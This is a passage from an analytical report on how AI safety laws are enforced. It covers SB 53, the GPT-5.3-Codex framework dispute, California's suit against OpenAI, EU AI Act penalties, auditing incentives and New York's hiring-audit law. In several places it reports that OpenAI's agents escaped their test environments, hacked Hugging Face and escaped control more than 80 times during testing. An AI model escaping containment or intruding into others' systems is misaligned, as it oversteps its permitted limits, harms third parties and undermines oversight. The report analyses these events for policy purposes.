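The two sides disputed the facts as well as the wording. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute measures while it develops better tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind. Because OpenAI had not published that level, neither side could show that the other was wrong.

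OpenAI's clarification also creates a problem for its defence. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the explanation in the safety report added a condition that was not in the framework, it looks like a change, and OpenAI should have treated it as one. Otherwise, the original wording must already have included the autonomy condition, and OpenAI would have to show where.

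The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has taken no known public action on the complaint since then. The office may have investigated and found no breach, or it may never have investigated, and outsiders cannot tell which. Other developers, who could face the same question about their own frameworks, therefore don't know whether California accepts OpenAI's reading.

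### What the Attorney General would have to prove

A case like this could rest on a claim that OpenAI failed to follow its framework or a claim that it misled people about following it. The evidence for the two would overlap, but SB 53 treats good faith differently in each.

| | Failure to follow the framework | Misleading statement about following it |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | The framework required a safeguard, and the company did not apply it | The company made a statement that was materially false or misleading |
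| Does good faith excuse the company? | The act contains no such exception | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances |
| Main evidence | The framework's wording, test results, records of the release decision | The public statement, compared with internal records |
| Disputed point for GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy | Whether OpenAI reasonably believed that it had complied |

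OpenAI's argument about ambiguity would help it much more against a claim that it misled the public than against a claim that it failed to follow its own framework. If the wording supports two readings and OpenAI honestly chose one, its statement that it complied may well have been reasonable. But a company that sincerely misreads its framework still fails to follow it, so the Attorney General could accept everything OpenAI said about its intentions and still bring the second claim.

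A court would then have to choose a reading. American courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. They often read an unclear law that imposes penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. A safety framework is neither a contract nor a law, although breaching it can lead to a penalty. The legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and a judge could take that as a reason to hold companies to the stricter reading. No court is known to have decided this yet.

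Even if the state won on the wording, it would have to show that the framework duty covered this model. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes the computation used to train any earlier model the developer built on, so a specialised version like GPT-5.3-Codex is more likely to be covered. In its public reply, OpenAI said that it had complied and did not claim that the model fell outside the law. In court the state would still need figures on training computation, which the company holds.

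If OpenAI's reading is right, the state has the harder task of proving that the model had long-range autonomy. In a civil case, it normally has to show that this is more likely than not. If independent experts put the probability at 30%, the state would lose under a framework that requires safeguards when a model has the ability. Under a framework that requires them unless the company can rule out the ability, the same 30% would be strong evidence of a breach. The second wording is much better for safety because the company has to resolve the uncertainty before release, but SB 53 lets the developer choose the wording.

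### The suit of November 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta said that month that he was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

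On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of knowing its models were dangerous and testing them in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This allegation is very close to the idea behind SB 53, but the complaint's first page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. It is unconfirmed whether the state also relies on SB 53.

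A prosecutor has good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, whereas California is asking the court to change how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about any business practice, while SB 53's ban on false statements covers only those about the framework or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. OpenAI could argue that an intrusion in which nobody was hurt has little to do with either.

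A claim under SB 53 could still succeed. The law requires a developer's framework to cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI's framework firmly promised to isolate or monitor such models, the break-in would be evidence that the company broke that promise, even if it never had to report the incident to the state.

OpenAI has responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies probably do have the same problem, but that would be a weak defence against an allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls.

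Bonta's investigation also shows how much a regulator can learn by asking. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the handful of times the public knew about in the summer. He says the company then refused to give details of all of them and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

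Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so four non-profit organisations sued under the Unfair Competition Law in November instead. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs under that law normally have to show they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future disaster.

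### Changing the promise

A developer can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Developers may amend a framework at any time if they publish each material change and a justification within 30 days. They do not need the state's approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

The 30 days allowed for publishing an amended framework leave room for a dispute. Suppose tests on 1 March show that a new model has reached a threshold at which the framework requires an expensive safeguard. The developer deletes the requirement on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March and publishes the amended framework on 1 April. Until then, the public framework would still include the deleted requirement. The Attorney General could argue that the release was a breach because a developer must follow its published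 framework. The developer could reply that it followed the amended framework and published the change on time. SB 53 does not clearly settle the point, although the developer must publish a transparency report with the model, and that report would be misleading if it implied that the old safeguard was in place.

Anthropic weakened a safety commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had set out its capability thresholds since 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

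California might not have been able to enforce the old pledge anyway. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can thus keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. SB 53 would also allow a developer to make the same change to its binding framework, as long as it announced and explained the change.

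This freedom has some benefits. The first model that UK AISI tried on its hardest cyber test made the test obsolete, and a developer that could never revise its thresholds would soon be following useless ones. Companies would also promise much less if they could never withdraw their promises. Anthropic's old pledge was unusually demanding, and few companies would make such a pledge if it bound them forever.

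The Attorney General has some power over amendments, because the justification for a change is itself a public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If a developer wrote that new evidence had made a safeguard unnecessary, while its internal messages showed that the safeguard was delaying a release, the justification could be a false statement under SB 53. A company that openly said it was weakening a safeguard to keep up with rivals would not face this claim, so the requirement to justify changes promotes honesty more than safety.

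Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more of developers than adopting a plan of their choice, being honest about it and not violating it. Research on the plans suggests that they commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had defined in numbers how much risk it would accept, or said at what capability level it would pause development.

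These scores measure the frameworks against good practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. SB 53 does not require companies to meet that standard, so one that scores 8% might still be fully compliant. The scores also measure only what companies write. A developer might take more care than its framework promises, and SB 53 gives it a reason to leave the extra measures out, because the state can fine it for breaking a promise but not for omitting one.

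### Adding an outside check

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Enforcement in the first year has largely followed that pattern. A watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint after reading public documents, and the investigation of OpenAI began after the victim of a hack went public.

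Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, are more hopeful. They say SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, and they expect the state's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be, to be decisive for years to come. But the act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer, approve its framework or write rules on how detailed it must be. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, and the Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its means of evaluation.

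Illinois has gone further with S.B. 315, which will require annual outside audits from 2028. Auditors can find breaches that no employee has reported and no victim has noticed. But the audits start two years after California's framework duty, and developers will have released many models by then.

New York's supervising office will sit within its Department of Financial Services, which is experienced in supervising banks and insurers. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November, before the law takes effect. Registration gives the office a list of developers, so it can at least notice when one has not published a framework. Staff who read every framework each year would also learn which wording causes trouble. They will still depend on the companies for evidence of what happened before a release, because New York dropped its proposed audit requirement.

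California's legislators have considered two ways of involving private experts. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against certain lawsuits over harm from those models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Whether either bill became law is unconfirmed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards by early October 2026 but does not identify them.

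SB 813's legal defence is a clever incentive because companies would want the certificate even if nobody required it. But the defence would also make a bad certificate more harmful. If a certifier approved an unsafe model, the public would lose its safety check and victims might lose part of their right to compensation.

Courts could also impose outside checks. Florida's attorney general has asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The order could take effect much sooner than Illinois's audits, but it would bind only OpenAI.

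Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This duty would be the same for every developer, and a company could not remove it by amending its framework. It would partly fix the weakness of letting companies write their own rules, although the state would still need someone to check that the monitoring works.

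### Private auditors: skill, speed and who pays

The argument for private auditors is mostly practical. A state law office knows how to run an investigation but seldom employs people who can read an AI agent's logs. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that after SB 53 passed, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and several "investigative technologists". An auditing firm can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, use the same team for several developers and learn good practice from each of them. It can also check a model before release, whereas a prosecutor usually gets involved afterwards.

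Auditing a framework requires less specialist skill than testing a model from scratch. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have listed every safeguard the framework required for a High rating, asked for proof of each, and found within days that OpenAI was relying on an autonomy condition that readers of the framework disputed. OpenAI could then have amended the framework before the release. Many breaches are probably this undramatic, and a competent outsider with access to the documents would catch them.

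The main objection is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports a serious breach risks losing the client. Only a few companies in the world train models large enough to need this service, so losing one would hurt an auditing firm much more than it would if the firm had hundreds of clients.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report truthfully. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other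 people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a company followed its safety framework, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the conflict of interest is the same, and the remedy would be affordable. A state could collect a fee from every large developer, assign the auditors itself, and re-examine a few audits each year. With so few developers, it could not assign auditors at random from a large pool, but developers would no longer choose their own.

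Paying auditors from a public fund would not remove every conflict, because an auditor may hope to work for the company next year. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one writer of their report has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Nothing suggests that these moves influenced the report, but they are a sign that California could face the same shortage of independent experts as the AI Office. A ban on working for a developer for a year or two after auditing it would help, but some good candidates would refuse the job.

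Even an honest auditor can only check a company against the framework the company wrote. If the framework sets a high threshold for danger and promises few safeguards, the audit will be clean. Illinois's audits could therefore make developers more likely to keep their promises but also give them another reason to promise less, unless legislators set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

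## Opening a case and setting a penalty

When an audit, a test or a complaint points to a breach, the regulator must decide how to respond. California's Attorney General can settle with the company or sue it. The European Commission has more options under the AI Act. It can talk to the developer, accept a binding promise, demand changes, take the model off the market or impose a fine.

### The Commission's options

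The mildest option is a structured dialogue, which the AI Office can open before it makes a formal demand. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce a danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour without a finding that it broke the law. Such a deal can improve safety within months, but it gives other developers no ruling to guide them. If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

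The Commission can also "request" measures, and a developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign companies. Oddly, it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. For those models, the Commission can request new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and no such evaluation is publicly known.

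The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition, as long as the step is "necessary and appropriate". On paper, the Commission could therefore ask OpenAI to withdraw a model before it could ask for a more secure test environment. A court would probably object if the Commission withdrew a model without first trying a milder measure, so in practice most safety orders would follow an evaluation.

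In an emergency, the European Commission can take interim measures before it opens a case. Its July 2026 regulation on proceedings allows them if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer broke the law.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission normally opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission then either fines the developer or closes the case by decision.

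The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to do this. Every formal request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A developer that has heard nothing since it answered the August letters therefore can't conclude that the Commission is satisfied.

The July incidents also happened before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that it cannot punish them for that conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case against a breach that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company had not corrected.

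### The maximum fine

Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The European Commission's official text, which includes the July 2026 amendments, sets the same maximum of 3% or €15 million for all four. Christoph is therefore mistaken in giving a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignored requests and refused access.

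The lower figure probably comes from another part of the Act. *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the compliance vendor Sorena, gives a maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading information, but lists this separately from the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

A company with a safety breach to hide could pay less by refusing an evaluation if the breach could cost it 3% of turnover and the refusal only 1%.

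Article 101 also helps to settle a disagreement among lawyers over whether a company can ignore a first request for information. It lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine, separately from giving a false answer. This favours the reading that a company must respond, although the European Commission's text of Article 91 only requires the request letter to warn about incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

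The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It cannot fine a developer for an accident that nobody could have foreseen, but a company that never checked whether its test environment was connected to the internet would struggle to argue that a resulting accident was unforeseeable. When setting the fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made, including those in the Code of Practice.

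### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking the law as a decision about costs and benefits. On this view, a fine deters a breach if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the offender is caught and punished, F is the size of the fine, and G is the gain from the breach. A 10% chance of a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million, so it deters only companies that stand to gain less than that.

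In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, p. Large fines attract legislators with small budgets because raising a fine in a statute costs nothing, while hiring more inspectors costs money. This approach has a limit, because p depends on several steps succeeding. If a regulator notices half of all breaches, can prove half of those, and fines the company in half of the proven cases, p is only 12.5%.

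Fines can be far larger in the EU than in California. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue. An EU fine of 3% would be $1.95 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

But only part of a company's revenue would come from a breach. Suppose skipping a required safety test lets a company of this size release a model earlier, and the model adds 5% to its revenue. The 5% is an assumption to show the scale. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be to deter the company.

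| Delay avoided | Gain | Chance of punishment needed with a $1 million fine | Chance needed with a $1.95 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $62 million | Not enough even at 100% | 3% |
| 30 days | $267 million | Not enough even at 100% | 14% |
| 90 days | $801 million | Not enough even at 100% | 41% |

SB 53's fines alone would not deter even the one-week shortcut. The Attorney General would need to prove more than 60 separate violations to cancel the gain. The table overstates the gain somewhat, since extra revenue brings extra costs, but a single $1 million fine would cover the profit only if that profit were under 2% of the extra revenue.

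The EU's maximum fine looks much more effective. With the 12.5% chance of punishment from the earlier example, it would deter the one-week shortcut and come close to deterring the 30-day one. But the Commission may impose far less than the maximum. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, $195 million, deterring the one-week shortcut would require a 32% chance of punishment, and even certain punishment would not deter the 30-day one.

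Article 101 refers to turnover in the preceding financial year, so if a company's revenue triples in a year, a fine of 3% is only 1% of its current revenue. A fine also requires a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, so developers can reasonably assume a lower p for this kind of accident than for missing paperwork.

### Costs beyond the fine

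A regulator can often cost a company more by ordering its model off the market than by fining it. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the revenue in the Anthropic example (again an assumption), losing access to the EU market would cost about $36 million a day, which would equal the maximum fine after 55 days. An interim measure could also take effect before the launch, when the company has most to lose from a delay. Withdrawal is therefore a powerful threat, but a regulator will hesitate to use it against a model that thousands of European firms depend on.

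The risk to its reputation also puts pressure on a company, particularly one that sells to banks and governments. But customers can react to a breach only if they hear about it. The Commission gave up some of this pressure in return for a quieter dialogue when it declined to name most of the companies that received its August letters.

A formal finding of a breach can also lead to civil suits, because victims can use it as evidence. Binding commitments are much less useful to them, since the Commission does not have to decide whether the company broke the law. A developer facing large damages claims may therefore accept demanding commitments to avoid a finding. This gives the Commission more bargaining power than the size of its fines suggests.

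Fines are less effective than the formula implies for other reasons too. It treats a company as a single person who weighs the whole cost, but the managers who decide to release a model may have left by the time a fine arrives. It also assumes that the company knows it is breaking a rule, but Commissioner Virkkunen's remark that developers are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing suggests that some companies do not. A fine for negligence can still give developers a reason to check what their agents are doing.

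### Starting with persuasion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that companies obey rules for many reasons, including a sense of duty and concern for their reputation, and that a regulator who punishes everyone from the start wastes money and makes willing companies resentful. A regulator should begin with persuasion, get tougher only if a company does not cooperate, and ease off once the company has fixed the problem.

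They drew the possible responses as a pyramid. Persuasion is the base, because it should be enough in most cases. Warnings come next, then penalties, and at the top is the loss of the right to do business. The top matters even if the regulator hardly ever uses it, because a company has more reason to cooperate at the persuasion stage if it believes that refusing will lead to something worse.

This fits the AI Act well, with dialogue at the base, followed by requests for information, evaluations and requested measures, and fines and withdrawal at the top. The AI Office's stated preference for talking first also fits. The European Commission expected the Office to continue its technical dialogues after August and "if anything, intensify" them. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official also promised developers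 a "constructive dialogue".

But a regulator that wants to avoid conflict would say the same, and would act the same way in its first months, since both approaches start with talking. The two approaches differ in how the regulator reacts when talking fails.

| Situation | Responsive regulation | Avoiding conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives an incomplete answer | A binding demand with a deadline, or an evaluation | Another round of ordinary questions |
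| It breaks a commitment | A tougher measure than last time | A new commitment of the same kind |
| It fixes the problem | The regulator closes the case and explains what changed | The case fades away without an announcement |
| Two companies commit similar breaches | Similar treatment, unless one cooperates more | Milder treatment for the one more likely to fight |

Putting the November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the right-hand column would be unfair so far, because they were more specific than the August letters. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had corrected their practices after the incidents. That is a sensible question to ask before deciding whether to escalate, but a third round of ordinary questions on the same incidents would be harder to defend.

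Outsiders can apply this test only if the regulator publishes its steps. It should at least announce when it makes a binding demand, accepts commitments or closes a case, though it doesn't have to disclose the evidence.

Some critics want the Commission to escalate early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major accident. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory partly supports her, because persuasion works only while companies believe the threat behind it.

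### The record under the Digital Services Act

The best evidence of how the European Commission may behave comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission enforces it directly and can fine these platforms up to 6% of turnover. The Commission's list of its actions up to 6 November 2026 gives the dates of the three cases that have ended in a fine.

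| Company | First request | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Days from request to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 October 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 785 |
| Temu | 28 June 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 699 |
| AliExpress | 6 November 2023 | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 987 |

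The Commission opened proceedings two to four months after its first request, but took about two to three years to reach a fine. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, told the European Parliament that the Commission was taking "swift and decisive action", which describes how it opened cases better than how it concluded them. Even after the preliminary findings, the companies waited 10 to 17 months for a decision.

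If the AI Office kept the same pace after its letters of 24 August 2026, it would open its first proceedings between the end of October and the end of December 2026, and impose its first fine between July 2028 and May 2029. By early December it was therefore behind the X case but not yet behind the other two. This comparison favours the AI Office because it leaves out the year the office spent in dialogue with developers before sending its first formal letter.

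A fine in 2028 would also come late, because the industry replaces its best models every few months and hardly anyone would still be using the model that led to the fine. In its defence, the Commission says that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services rather than penalties for their own sake, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The need for solid evidence is a good reason for some delay, but it doesn't explain why the Commission took 67 days to open proceedings against X and nearly three years to open them against Booking.com.

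Most companies that receive a request are not fined. The Commission's list shows requests to 23 services. By early November 2026, 12 of them had faced formal proceedings and three (13%) had been fined. That percentage only approximates Becker's p, since some of the 23 may have done nothing wrong and some cases are still open. Still, a company looking at this record would hardly expect a first request to lead to a fine.

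The fines were also well below the maximum. AliExpress belongs to Alibaba, whose annual revenue is well over €100 billion, so the record fine was at most about half a percent of the group's revenue. enikos.gr's *Γιατί η Κομισιόν επέβαλε πρόστιμο-μαμούθ 550 εκατ. ευρώ στην AliExpress* reports that the Commission counted the newness of the DSA in AliExpress's favour. The first AI developer to face a fine would surely ask for the same discount. The DSA record is therefore weak on the deterrence model.

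It looks better as an example of responsive regulation. The strongest case is TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission asked TikTok about it on 17 April 2024, opened proceedings five days later and announced that it intended to order an interim suspension. This credible threat led TikTok to suspend the feature within two days, which a fine might not have achieved in years. In August the Commission closed the case after TikTok promised to withdraw the feature permanently from the EU, according to Cullen International (2024).

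The AliExpress case combined persuasion and punishment. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments on some problems and issued preliminary findings on others. Those findings led to the fine. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it ignored the company's improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The Commission had based the fine on conduct up to June 2025, so later improvements could not undo the breach.

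The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that, after the fine, AliExpress still had three months to submit a plan for fixing the breach and risked periodic penalties, which add up until a company complies. The Commission has already accepted such plans from X and Temu. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate for them, so it is less clear how the Commission would press an AI developer to comply after a fine.

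Other cases fit the theory less well. The Commission first questioned Meta about Facebook and Instagram in October 2023 and told the company in October 2025 that it appeared to be in breach. By early December 2026 it had not fined Meta, though it had closed one of its cases after Meta promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content. One possible explanation is caution towards American firms, since X is the only American company among the three that paid and President Trump has threatened the EU over such fines. Another is that the cases against Meta raise harder questions than cases about counterfeit goods.

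The AliExpress decision is probably the most useful precedent for the AI Office, because the Commission penalised the company for a poor risk assessment. According to The Brussels Times, AliExpress had relied on a single number that did not properly measure whether its moderation worked, and had overestimated how well it detected illegal products. The Commission ran its own tests and found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many of these products before removing them. An AI developer whose safety report relies on one flattering benchmark could face the same argument. But testing whether a model can break into a network is much harder than testing a shopping site, and the AI Office has yet to show that it can do it.

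### Enforcers that do not need an AI law

A regulator can sometimes punish an AI company under a law that does not mention AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. It is unconfirmed which practices the FTC is examining or whether it plans to bring a case.

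The FTC does not have to show that a model crossed a compute threshold. If a developer told customers that it kept its models securely contained, and its records showed repeated escapes, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. It would be harder to bring a case against a developer that had made no such claim, because the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair. An unfair practice is one that causes consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

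For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually can't impose a fine. It obtains an order governing the company's conduct, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Those penalties can come years later and be large. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of a 2012 privacy order, under a law that dates from 1914. The payment was 5,000 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

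The Commission has similar options outside the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. At the end of August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the same law. For risks that ChatGPT creates for its users, OpenAI will therefore face a maximum fine of 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models.

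These older laws give regulators tested procedures and, in some cases, larger penalties. But they were written to address harm to customers and the public, and none of them requires a developer to report a training run or let officials test an unreleased model. A regulator that relies on them will usually learn of a dangerous model only after something has gone wrong.

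## What happened with two older rules: hiring-algorithm audits and chip export limits

The European and American laws on frontier AI have been enforceable for less than a year, but two older rules have a longer record. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips above a performance threshold since October 2022, so chip makers have had four years to design products around that threshold. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and it relies on companies to decide whether the law covers them and to publish documents about themselves.

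### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set 5 July 2023 as the date enforcement would start, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

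Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year but notes that the law does not define what counts as a single violation. An employer that screens 1,000 people in a day with one tool could owe $1.5 million for that day if each applicant counts separately, or $1,500 if the tool counts once.

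Auditors measure bias with the impact ratio, which AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* defines as follows:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and passes 100 of them to an interview, a rate of 50%. It also screens 150 women and passes 60, a rate of 40%. The men have the higher rate, so the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. Auditors calculate ratios the same way for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

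American employment law usually treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb from federal regulations, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law if it publishes the figure. Publishing it could provoke a federal discrimination case, however, so employers with the worst results have the strongest incentive not to publish.

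The ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor groups together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. The invented figures below show how merging can hide a problem.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
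| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs merged | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

In each job, women pass at a lower rate than men, and their impact ratio falls below the four-fifths line. In the merged data, women pass at a higher rate than men, because most women applied for job A, where the tool passes a larger share of both sexes. An auditor who followed the city's example would report an impact ratio of 1 for women and 0.8 for men.

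According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also do not specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. A regulator that wants to challenge a poor audit therefore has few written standards to cite. The AI Office has the same problem with the phrase "state of the art".

### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, in the first months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

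The study does not describe these figures as mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's judgment. Two employers can use the same software and only one of them be covered, depending on how much weight their recruiters give to the score, which an outsider cannot see. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may have an audit that it prefers to hide, or may never have heard of the law. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

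Some evidence suggests that employers used the definition to avoid the law. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one adviser put their audits aside after the city published its final rules in April 2023. The companies said their staff were involved enough in decisions that the law didn't cover their tools. Some of them may have been right, but the rule let each company decide for itself whether it was covered, and nobody checked those decisions.

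Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools could have been fair, or employers with bad results could just as easily have found a reason not to publish. The study gives employers' discretion as a possible explanation. By September 2024, a public tracker had recorded audits from 25 companies, two of which had taken theirs down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

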